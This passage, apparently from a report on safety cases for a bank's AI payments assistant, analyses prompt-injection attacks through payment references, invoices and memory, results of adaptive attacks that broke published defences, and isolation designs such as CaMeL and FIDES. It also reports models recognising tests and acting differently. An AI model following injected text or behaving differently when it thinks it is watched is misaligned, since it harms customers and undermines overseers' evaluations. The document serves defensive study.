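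The amount can leak data in the same way, since a payment of up to €250 can be any of 25,000 amounts. Context 3 restricts only the text fields, so Goal 1 could be true even if the balance leaks through the amount. The bank would have to extend Context 3 or accept this leak in writing.

Saved notes need no separate payment limit, because any payment caused by a false note still has to go through the payment service.

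### Prevention, channel by channel

The bank divides Goal 2 by the routes through which hostile text reaches the model. Dividing it by action would not help much, because one action, "show an answer", can display any sentence. Reviewers can check the list of routes too, since the bank's software assembles everything the model reads.

- Strategy 3, under Goal 2: Argue over every untrusted channel in Context 2.
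- Goal 2.1: The stated rate holds for payment references and payee names.
- Goal 2.2: The stated rate holds for emailed invoices.
- Goal 2.3: The stated rate holds for text that customers paste into the chat.
- Goal 2.4: The stated rate holds for notes in the assistant's memory.
- Solutions 2.1 and 2.2: Reports of adaptive attacks through each channel.

Testers can use the lists of attack types to plan tests of every known type through every channel. The lists may be incomplete, but Goal 2 does not require complete lists because it claims only a rate under stated conditions.

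Goals 2.3 and 2.4 have no solutions yet, because pasted text carries the customer's label and tests of the memory have to run over several conversations. GSN marks such goals with a hollow diamond at the bottom of the box, which Yu and colleagues say means the author still has to develop that line of argument.

The bank needs outside help with Goal 2 because that goal depends heavily on a model somebody else trained. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) gives model developers the continuing task of defending against prompt injection and poisoned memory. Organisations that deploy agents can restrict permissions, isolate the agent and monitor it, so the bank can produce most of the evidence for Goals 1 and 3 itself.

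In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined a fictional robotics company's decision about using an AI coding agent. They found that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which could be built into their own safety cases, but that developers of the most advanced models do not currently provide one.

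### Detection and recovery

Goal 3 covers injections that succeed within the limits, as well as misleading answers:

- Strategy 4, under Goal 3: Argue over noticing the attack, stopping it and compensating the customers.
- Goal 3.1: The bank notices a successful injection within one day.
- Solution 3.1: Exercises in which staff plant harmless test instructions and record how long the monitoring team takes to find them.
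- Goal 3.2: Staff on duty can switch off the payment tool within ten minutes of an alarm.
- Solution 3.2: Timed drills, including at night.
- Goal 3.3: Every affected customer gets their money back.
- Solution 3.3: A refund policy and records of refunds after the exercises.

Most of this evidence concerns people, because a gate cannot enforce a duty to act. Huang's example is a rule that an agent must run a diagnostic after every repair. A gate can refuse calls, but it can't make the agent run the diagnostic, just as the payment service can't make anyone phone a customer.

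Forged invoices are a weak point in Goal 3.1. A payment of €180 to a false plumber breaks no limit and matches what the customer asked for. The fraud may go unnoticed until the real plumber asks, three weeks later, why nobody has paid. The exercises in Solution 3.1 would not detect this, since a forged invoice need not contain any instructions. The bank should therefore move forged invoices into a separate goal and mark it as undeveloped.

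A lack of alarms would not prove that an agent followed its rules. Huang applied several checkers to 456 recorded runs of AI agents handling telecom customers' problems. The benchmark's own scoring flagged 231 runs as failures, and three further checks raised the total to 407. Huang does not treat the remaining 49 as evidence of compliance, because no check covered every requirement.

### Marking what is missing

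Huang's method classifies each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed, which is more informative than the hollow diamond alone. If the reviews and tests of the payment service go well, the bank might list Goals 1.1 to 1.3 as established. Goal 1.4 would be addressed but not established until ordinary code selects the invoice number, and Goals 2.3 and 2.4 would be unaddressed.

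Assumptions need similar care, because GSN lets an author leave them unsupported. Dykstra (2026) proposes in *Accountable partial understanding* that organisations track the assumptions behind an agent's authority, make someone responsible for them, and keep a register of what they still do not know. Assumption 1 includes the claim that the attacker does not control the confirmation screen. The bank could make the head of the mobile app team responsible for this assumption and record that malware able to draw over the app would make it false.

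A risk committee that sees these gaps can wait for more evidence or change the assistant. If the bank releases the assistant without a memory, Goal 2.4 is no longer needed. If the bank stops the assistant from requesting payments in any conversation that contains pasted text, Goal 2.3 only has to cover misleading answers. Both changes make the assistant less convenient, but the bank can make them without waiting for a better model.

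## What can attack tests show?

Goal 2 caps the share of test scenarios in which the assistant misleads a customer or requests an unwanted payment. The bank's evidence for this goal comes from adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps revising the text in response to the defence. The success rates that researchers and model makers publish range from zero to nearly 100%, sometimes for the same model. Much of the difference comes from how hard the testers tried.

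### How an injection test works

Suppose testers want to find out whether a payment reference can make the payments assistant send money to a stranger. They take four steps:

1. They build a scenario: a copy of the assistant, an invented customer with a few months of transactions, an ordinary request such as "what did I spend in March?", and a goal for the attacker, such as a €200 payment to a particular account.
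2. They plant the attacker's text in one of the transactions. The assistant has to read that transaction during the test, or the attack fails for a reason that has nothing to do with resistance.
3. They run the assistant, up to an agreed number of attempts. In a static test, the texts come from a fixed list. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees what happened and writes the next text accordingly. Even an unchanged text can be worth sending again, because an LLM may respond differently each time.
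4. They check for success. For a payment, a short program can look for the €200 in the simulated bank's records.

The testers can report successes as a share of attempts or of scenarios. Suppose they make 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios and succeed 80 times, which is 1% of attempts. If all 80 successes fall in one scenario, they have beaten 2.5% of the scenarios, but if two fall in each, they have beaten all of them. Goal 2 counts scenarios because an attacker who finds one text that works can send it again.

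A single successful attack refutes a claim that a system resists prompt injection, but failed attacks support the claim only to the extent that they resemble what a real attacker would try. Tests that reuse a list of old attacks may not resemble this.

### Twelve broken defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of test on twelve well-known defences. Most of the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero, using fixed lists of attacks or general-purpose attack programs not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, broke all twelve defences.

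Their automated attacks run in a loop. An LLM proposes candidate texts, the testers run them against the defended system and score how close each one came to succeeding, and the LLM writes variations on the best. In one version, the testers also retrain the attacking LLM during the loop to improve its proposals. The testers tuned existing kinds of attack to each defence and used a lot of computing power to run them.

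| Defence | How it works | Meant to stop | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Injection | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an automatically optimised protective prompt | Jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
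| StruQ | Trains the model to keep instructions and data apart | Injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate model | Injection | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate model | Injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Injection | Bypassed in every case |
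| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and flags repeated tool calls | Injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

All of these defences are in-band, meaning they rely on a model to recognise or resist hostile text. The contrast with static tests is sharpest on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplaces that includes a bank. The benchmark's own fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate against their defence.

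The rates in the table cannot be used to rank the defenses, because the tests defined success differently. An attack on StruQ succeeded if it made the model print a chosen phrase. An attack on Data Sentinel succeeded if it made the model sort messages into spam and normal when the user had asked about the messages' mood. Neither result would cost a bank customer money, but an attacker who can change a model's task in one way may well be able to change it in others.

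Many of the successful texts did not look like attacks. Some presented the malicious action as a step the assistant had to complete before doing what the user wanted. One that passed a filter read like a routine note about company policy. The filter at bunq failed for the same reason. Tightening such a filter also blocks more legitimate text.

Nasr and colleagues held an online competition in which more than 500 participants, with limited information and feedback, broke every defence they were set against. The researchers also used a search program to attack defences, and a bank might object that they gave it too much help. When it attacked filters, the program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger sending payment references would never see. They also put no limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not what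 it would cost. On a selected set of scenarios, the program succeeded in 69%, while the participants between them succeeded in all.

The second half of the objection is stronger. A result obtained with unlimited computing power refutes a claim that a filter stops injection, but the bank cannot use it to work out how many points the attack would score on the Common Criteria scale. To score the attack, testers have to record their time and resources. The twelve defences were also a selection of prominent ones, so the result does not prove that every in-band defence would fail. It does show that a near-zero result in a developer's own static test is very weak evidence.

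### How much of the gap comes from adaptation?

He, Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison of seven in-band defences against injection in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026). They averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each defence. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the average rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

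Some of that rise may come from the choice of cases. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases, but they lacked the resources to run every adaptive attack on all of them, so they chose 40 cases in which the model was vulnerable. One would expect a higher rate on those cases even if the attackers had adapted nothing. Running the static attacks again on the same 40 cases would separate the two effects.

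Absolute attack success rates are also hard to generalize from one test to another. Adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign here, but 71% to 96% of the time in tests by Nasr and colleagues, who used other models and cases.

### Attacks that succeed late

The result of an attack test depends as much on the number of attempts as on the method. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks against nine configurations of a chatbot, one of them with no defence. The chatbot had to protect three secrets in its system prompt, such as a database access code, from its own user, so these were direct injections. An LLM wrote ten attacks per round and used the replies to plan the next round.

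After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, no defended configuration had leaked everything, and the worst leaks from some were trivial. Deep and colleagues then let the campaigns continue for up to 500 rounds. Filtering the input failed in round 39, security rules in the system prompt in round 49, and marking the user's text as data in round 84. Telling the model which instructions had priority failed in round 247, and repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt failed in round 277.

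In these failures, the attacker got nothing or a stray phrase from the instructions for most of the campaign, and then a single reply revealed nearly everything. A tester who stopped at round 200 would have seen no trend that predicted the failure at round 247.

The order in which the defences failed may be partly due to chance, since Deep and colleagues describe repeated runs only for the configurations that never leaked. Their conclusion that every defence relying on the model eventually broke also needs qualifying. When they combined all the defences except a filter on the output, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret scores 0.30, so the attacker got fragments but no complete secret. This combination did better than any of the five defences alone, but the result doesn't rule out a worse leak from further attacks.

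Deep and colleagues also tested three models with their normal safety settings on and no added defence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 disclosed everything within ten rounds, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak, which contained all three secrets. Because each model wrote the attacks on itself, Claude may have resisted better or may have been a poorer attacker.

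### What the Opus 5 tests measured

Newer models do much better on many tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives results for several surfaces, the settings in which an agent works. Some results come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, covering coding, computer use and other tools. An attacker drawing on these attacks succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time in one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. For the previous model, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. Against the best model from another company, the attacker succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

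The competitors wrote these attacks by trial and error, and Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on many models. For Opus 5 the test was static, because nobody revised the attacks after seeing how it responded.

Anthropic tested three surfaces separately, with these results when the model reasoned in writing before acting:

| Surface | Scenarios and attempts | Successes without injection safeguards | Successes with safeguards |
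|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Computer use | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Browser | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | None |

For coding and computer use, the safeguards were probes, which flag text in tool results that looks like an injected instruction. For the browser, Anthropic used auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

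The averages hide much higher success rates in a few scenarios. The 0.54% for computer use amounts to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario, where the attacker succeeded about one time in 13. In the browser tests, about 48 attempts succeeded, all in 11 scenarios with ten attempts each, so more than four in ten attempts worked in those scenarios. These rates, rather than the averages, are relevant to an attacker who can choose which scenario to target.

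The coding test used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan had optimised Shade on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models, then transferred it to Opus 5, so the attack was static with respect to Opus 5. The test therefore supports claims only about attackers who cannot practise on the target, whereas the attacker in Context 2 can.

The zero in the browser tests probably has the same weakness. In a later account of its browser tests, Anthropic says testers developed the attacks on Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. If the July attacks were developed the same way, nobody had adapted them to auto mode. In July, Anthropic was also still setting up the bug bounty in which outsiders would attack Opus 5 directly.

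### The same model two months later

In September 2026, Anthropic published the system card for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, and tested Opus 5 again alongside it. The results for Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts each, had changed a great deal:

| Test of Opus 5 | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| July, original attacker | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
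| September, original attacker | 2.68% of attempts, 27 scenarios | 0.39% of attempts, 11 scenarios |
| September, stronger attacker | 90.93% of attempts, 40 scenarios | 18.21% of attempts, 40 scenarios |

The first increase probably comes mostly from a safeguard in the September tests rather than from the attacker. The safeguard, meant to prevent hacking, is a classifier that routes suspicious requests to the older Opus 4.8. In the coding test of Opus 5, it rerouted 57% of the requests that got a valid response. Opus 4.8 resists injection less well, so the safeguard appears to have made the product more vulnerable to injection. The July result, though a fair description of the model, was therefore a poor guide to the product customers were using.

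The second increase in the success rate, about 34-fold, came from a new version of the attacker, Shade, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on a wider variety of attacks. The probes still stopped most attempts, but with 200 attempts per scenario, Shade succeeded at least once in every scenario.

Anthropic regards this test as highly permissive and unrepresentative of real threats, because the attacker optimises on the same scenarios used in the test. It points out that real attackers usually don't know the target system and risk detection with each attempt. The bank can't count on attackers lacking knowledge, since they can study the assistant from an ordinary account. The risk of detection might protect it, if it would notice thousands of strange payment references. Anthropic intends to use the stronger attacker as its main coding benchmark.

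Two tests of the same model can give very different results. Gray Swan enlarged its benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Fable 5.1 did better on it than any other model Anthropic had tested. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time in one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.4% and 4.8% for Opus 5. In the benchmark's coding scenarios, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.3% within 15 attempts. The stronger version of Shade, also tested on coding, succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 56.87% of single attempts, and in 12.80% with probes in place.

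All the successful attacks in that last test were against the older model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests, and none of those attacks worked. This is encouraging, but the classifier decided which requests Fable 5.1 received, and they may have been the less dangerous ones. The results on tool use are more relevant to the payments assistant. In those tests, the classifier intervened less than 10% of the time, and no benchmark attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts, though these attacks also came from a fixed list.

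Gray Swan's experience suggests that a model's score depends heavily on which attacks are on the fixed list. Models that contestants had targeted usually do worse on the benchmark, because some of the attacks fit them closely. Anthropic therefore now reports results only for models that were not targets. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it leaves out the case the bank has to worry about, in which someone has spent time attacking its particular system.

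Newer models have already come out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A bank that adopts Fable 5.2 cannot assume that the September results for Fable 5.1 apply to it.

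### Does the model behave differently in a test?

Newer models also raise a doubt that older software did not, because they may recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it. In 43% of transcripts, the judge's score indicated that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5.

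cheema's complaint is that Anthropic says little about how the behaviour changed. These were general audits and not injection tests, so nobody can read off from them how much an injection test overstates resistance, or whether it does so at all. But a model that takes a payment reference for part of a test could be more suspicious of it than it would be at work. The bank can reduce the risk by making its invented customers realistic, with years of dull transactions and the occasional misspelt reference. It can also run the same attacks in an obviously artificial setting and compare the two rates.

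### When should a test count as evidence?

Before the bank attaches a report to Goal 2, somebody who did not run the test should check it against six requirements.

The testers must have attacked the same system that customers will use. For the payments assistant, this means the release named in Context 1, including its system prompt, tools, filters and any rule that passes requests to another model. A supplier's system card doesn't cover the parts the bank added. The testers also need to confirm that the settings were what they believed. Gray Swan discovered that several Claude models had been able to reason in runs it had labelled "without thinking", because a default had changed. The affected July figures went into a published system card before anyone noticed.

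The attacker must know the defences and be free to design attacks around them. The success rate of attacks against MELON rose from 76% to 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. Testing should involve human attackers as well as programs, because the competitors found much that the search program missed. Static tests are still useful for a narrower purpose. After each software update, the bank can rerun the old attacks with little effort to see whether a known vulnerability has returned.

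The report must state the budget and the stopping rule, and the bank should fix both before the test starts. If the testers can stop whenever they like, a clean result may only mean that they stopped before an attack succeeded. The budget should follow from the threat model. An attacker willing to lose €100 can send 5,000 payment references, so a test with 200 attempts is too small for that channel. The rule must also cover repairs. If the bank blocks the texts that worked and then repeats the test with the same texts, the adaptive test becomes a static one. The bank should instead commission a new campaign and keep the failed campaign's report in the file.

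Attack tests are more convincing when outsiders run them, because developers have a poor record of breaking their own defences. RETA, a defence proposed by He and colleagues, trains a model to check whether each action serves the user's request. In their tests, six adaptive attacks succeeded on average 2.92% of the time on one model and 3.75% on another, and none exceeded 10%. Those results are far better than the older defences achieved, and He and colleagues took adaptation seriously. But several of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked just as good in their designers' own tests, so an outside team should confirm RETA's results before a bank relies on them. Financial interests can also bias a test in either direction. Most of the researchers on the nine-configuration study work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such systems, and they recommend those tools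 in the paper. Anthropic's figure of 90.93% is more believable because a lower figure would have suited the company better.

The measure of success also needs checking. In the study by Deep and colleagues, the only defence that never leaked was a filter that blocked any reply containing a piece of the system prompt. It held through 15,000 attacks, alone or with the other defences. The scoring program looked for leaks in almost the same way, by searching replies for the secrets and for phrases from the prompt. If the model had spelt a secret backwards, the filter would have let it through and the scoring program would have recorded no leak. The lack of recorded leaks therefore shows that the filter catches word-for-word copies, which was already clear from its code. Nasr and colleagues warn that models acting as judges are unreliable too, because an attack can fool the judge along with the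 target, and they checked their successful attacks by hand.

The bank can use the simulated ledger to check for unwanted payments, provided that the program also searches for small payments with customer data in the reference field. People will have to check for misleading answers by reading at least a sample, including answers that the automatic judge rated harmless.

Finally, the assistant must still do its job. He and colleagues measure how often the agent completes the user's task, both without an attack and under attack. The first measure exposes an assistant that resists attacks only by refusing requests. The second detects a subtler failure, in which an attack stops the assistant from working. If the assistant refuses to summarise any account that contains a suspicious reference, a stranger can disable it for a customer by sending two cents with such a reference.

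Applied to the invented case, these requirements turn Solution 2.1 from a title into something a reviewer can dispute:

- Solution 2.1: Report of an adaptive test of payment references and payee names, on the release in Context 1 with all filters active. An outside firm, paid more for each success, had the full design and made 5,000 attempts in each of 60 scenarios, or stopped a scenario at its first success. A program checked the ledger, and two people read all answers that it flagged and a random 500 that it did not. The report gives the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded, and the share of ordinary requests completed with and without planted text.

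If the outside firm does as well as the stronger version of Shade did against Opus 5 with its probes on, it will succeed in every scenario. Goal 2 would then be false for any share below 100%, and the bank would have to rely on restricting what the assistant can do.

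## What can system design and formal proof show?

Tests can only cover attacks that somebody has thought of. A designer can instead restrict what the assistant's software will do once the model has read a stranger's text, and the restriction applies to every text, including new attacks. If the software cannot send money during a conversation about last month's spending, no instruction hidden in a payment reference can make it do so. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that reviewers can check such a mechanism against a specification rather than relying on trying known attacks. Aircraft engineers apply the same idea when they use a simple monitor to supervise a complex function.

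The payment limits in Goal 1 are an out-of-band defence because they work outside the model. They cap the loss, but a hijacked assistant can still pay a stranger €250. Researchers have built stricter designs that aim to stop the payment itself, but they also block some things customers want to do.

### Six restrictive patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes six ways to restrict an agent:

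- Action selector: the LLM picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result. If a customer asks about March, it picks "show March transactions" and the app displays them.
- Plan then execute: the LLM commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. An invoice cannot add a payment to the list, but it can alter the details of a planned one.
- Map-reduce: a separate LLM reads each document and returns something harmless, such as yes or no. A malicious invoice can then do little more than misreport itself.
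- Dual LLM: a privileged LLM plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined LLM reads the text but has no tools. The privileged LLM refers to the answers by variable name, and ordinary software fills in the values.
- Code then execute: the privileged LLM writes a short program that calls the tools and the quarantined LLM.
- Context minimisation: the software deletes the user's own words once they have served their purpose, so that pasted text cannot influence the final answer.

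An action selector would have been immune to the attack on bunq's assistant because its LLM never reads payment references. For the same reason, it couldn't tell a customer which of last month's payments went to the dentist.

### One payment through CaMeL

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines the code-then-execute pattern with labels on data. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, explain its parts while presenting a related design. Suppose a customer types "pay the plumber's invoice". The payment would go through five steps:

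1. The privileged LLM reads the customer's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a program. It has not seen the invoice. The program might be:

```
invoice = find_invoice("plumber")
bill = quarantined_llm("Extract account number and amount", invoice)
send_payment(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts to run the program. It fetches the invoice and attaches a label that records where the invoice came from and who may receive its contents.
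3. The quarantined LLM reads the invoice and returns an account number and an amount. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to empty the account, this LLM may well obey it. But it has no tools and cannot add a line to the program, so it can only return false details.
4. The interpreter gives both answers the invoice's label, because they were derived from the invoice.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the labels against the policy for the payment tool. The bank's policy might say that an account number must come from the customer or from the customer's saved payees. This one came from an email, so the interpreter refuses the payment or asks the customer to approve it.

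The check also catches a forged invoice that contains no instructions, because the check depends on where the account number came from. If the customer has already saved the plumber as a payee, the program can use the saved account number and make the payment without asking the customer.

Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantee depends on a correct and complete policy for every tool. Suppose the bank forgets to write one for the tool that edits saved payees. If a customer then asks the assistant to update the plumber's details from a letter, a false account number in the letter could end up in the trusted list.

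The assistant's memory needs the same treatment. In Girrens and Wang's example, an assistant stores an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA stores the label along with the data and shows the planner on Tuesday only a description of the stored data. A false account number in the invoice therefore stays untrusted however long it is stored.

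### Labels in FIDES, rules in Progent

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a design from Microsoft. Unlike CaMeL, which fixes its program at the start, FIDES lets the planning LLM choose the next step after each tool result, so it has to track what the planner has seen.

FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. When the software combines pieces, the result is untrusted if any piece is, and only people who may read every piece may read the result. This rule would stop a payment that carries the customer's balance in its reference field.

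Once the planner has read untrusted text, every call it requests counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks the consequential ones. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the planner only the variable names. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this technique, in both CaMeL and FIDES, to the dual-LLM pattern.

Sometimes the planner has to know what a document says, for example when the customer wants to pay an invoice only if it is overdue. FIDES can have an isolated LLM answer yes or no, and the policy can let the planner act on that single untrusted bit. An attacker may be able to make the answer wrong, but cannot fit an instruction into it.

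*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about tool calls instead of labels. An LLM reads the user's request and writes rules such as "allow reading the plumber's invoices". Ordinary code then blocks every call that no rule allows.

The LLM can propose new rules as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares them with the old rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, the software adopts new rules P′ automatically only if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning they allow no new calls. Rules that allow any new call need approval. An injection can cause the LLM to propose rules that allow a payment to the attacker, but the solver will detect that they allow a new call.

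This guarantee is only as good as the initial rules. If those rules already allow payments to any account, a payment to the attacker requires no wider permissions. Narisetty and colleagues note that Progent checks an argument's value but not where the value came from.

### Security and usefulness together

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplaces. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures for CaMeL showing that no injection within its threat model succeeded and that the agent completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

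FIDES gave up more task completion for security. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies switched on. But the share of banking tasks completed when there were no attacks fell from 98.8% to 52.5%. Many of these tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

Costa and colleagues also labelled as untrusted exactly the data fields that the benchmark's attacks use. Their result of zero is therefore good evidence that FIDES enforces its policy when the labels are right, but it is no evidence that a bank would label its own data correctly.

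Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of usefulness, even though they automatically approved every change that loosened the rules, to imitate a careless user. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model, and averaged three runs. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%. The defended agent needed about 15 times as many LLM calls per task. The drop in completion came from the messaging and office tasks, while completion of the banking tasks stayed at 31.9%.

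Narisetty and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack, which presented the malicious action as a step the user had already authorised. It was meant to fool the LLM that writes Progent's rules, but succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They suggest that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The attack used one handwritten template, which made it far weaker than the attacks that broke the twelve in-band defences. *AgentSys* (2026), which describes another isolation design, reports a somewhat harder test. An attacking LLM that revised its text after each failure succeeded 2.06% of the time, compared with 0.78% for a fixed attack on the same defence and 30.66% with no defence.

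In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of the lost usefulness. Their monitor, PACT, gives each argument of a tool call a role and a minimum level of trust. For example, an invoice could supply the text of a payment reference but not the account number. On the three strongest of five models, PACT stopped every attack and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL in the same test.

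The comparison has two weaknesses. First, with no defence, those three models resisted 96.3%, 96.3% and 88.9% of the attacks. With 27 injection tasks, that means only one, one and three attacks succeeded, so PACT had very few left to stop. (For the other two models, the paper's text gives PACT's security as 96.3%, but its results table gives 100%.) Second, Fan and colleagues describe CaMeL and FIDES as judging whole tool calls, whereas Costa and colleagues describe rules for single arguments in FIDES, and Girrens and Wang describe such rules in CaMeL. Part of PACT's lead may therefore come from the policies that CaMeL and FIDES had to use in this test.

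| Defence and test | Attack success, without and with the defence | Tasks completed, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, cited by Narisetty and colleagues | With: none within its threat model | 84%, 77% |
| FIDES on banking tasks, GPT-4o | 48 injections, none | 98.8%, 52.5% |
| Progent, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8%, 4.2% | 45.2%, 27.1% |
| PACT, GPT-4o-mini | 11.1%, none | 59.8%, 46.4% |
| CaMeL in the PACT test, GPT-4o-mini | 11.1%, none | 59.8%, 30.9% |

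The rows cover different models and tasks, so only the last two are directly comparable. CaMeL's performance loss ranges from 7 to almost 29 percentage points, which suggests that a bank cannot predict the loss from a paper and has to measure it on its own customers' requests.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that individual failures do not show containment to be ineffective in general. It discusses the objection that a capable enough model will eventually escape any containment, and mentions a system in which shared writable storage let supposedly isolated runs communicate. For the bank, that failure is a reason to examine the enforcing code at least as closely as the model.

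### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

A proof can cover every text an attacker might write if someone first defines "secure". The classical definition, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker sees depends on the user's secrets. This is too strict for a useful agent. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests has to tell strangers when its user is free.

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, published in November 2026, Brijesh Dongol of the University of Surrey compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but whose model never obeys untrusted text. A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker sends the same text, the user's secrets differ, and the attacker sees different results. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever it leaks the difference between two secrets, the reference agent can leak that difference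 too.

Suppose an email tells the meeting assistant to send its user's calendar, and the assistant obeys. The assistant is still relatively secure, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar with a genuine meeting request. If it also sends a password reset code, it is not relatively secure, because no meeting request would have revealed the code.

Dongol points out a loophole in the definition. Suppose an agent's job is to tell strangers whether they have guessed a secret number. For any two possible numbers, some guess would get a different answer for each, so an injection that reveals the whole number counts as relatively secure. A stricter version, uniform relative security, closes the loophole by fixing the reference agent's input without regard to the secret.

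### The fence theorem

In Dongol's simplest example of a leak, an agent looks up its user's account number, reads an email and summarises it. The agent can also fetch web pages. The attacker sends an email containing an instruction to fetch a page on the attacker's site, with the account number in the address. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker finds the number in the site's logs. The reference agent never fetches anything, so the injection alone causes the leak.

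In the secure version, the monitor withdraws the fetching tool when the agent reads the email. The model can still request the page, but the monitor blocks the request, so the attacker sees nothing. Dongol calls this withdrawal a fence.

The fence theorem generalises the example. Suppose the monitor revokes every tool that an injection can call as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, and no later input restores any of them. The agent is then relatively secure, whatever its plan and whatever text the model mistakes for an instruction. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing.

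The proof follows both agents step by step:

1. The model cannot obey a text before reading it, so every injected call comes after the first untrusted read.
2. By then the monitor has revoked the tool, so it refuses the call without any effect the attacker can see.
3. The reference agent waits during the refused call. Every other step is the same for both agents.
4. The attacker therefore sees the same messages from both, and the real agent leaks nothing extra.

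This argument also satisfies the uniform version of relative security. Dongol checked it in about 31,600 lines of code for Isabelle, a program that verifies each step of a proof. Claude Code helped generate the proofs, but this matters little for their correctness because Isabelle accepts only valid steps. A person still has to judge whether the definitions describe the bank's software.

If the agent withdraws the tool one step after reading the email, an injected call can run in between. Restoring the tool in the same conversation is also unsafe, because the email is still in the model's context. The bank would have to start a new session first.

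Dongol applied the method to 25 small agents. Marking untrusted text, as Spotlighting does, fails however the text is marked, because the theory allows for a language model that also follows instructions in marked text. A dual-LLM agent with CaMeL-style labels is secure against every injection in the formal model, but only because its monitor blocks even the legitimate reply.

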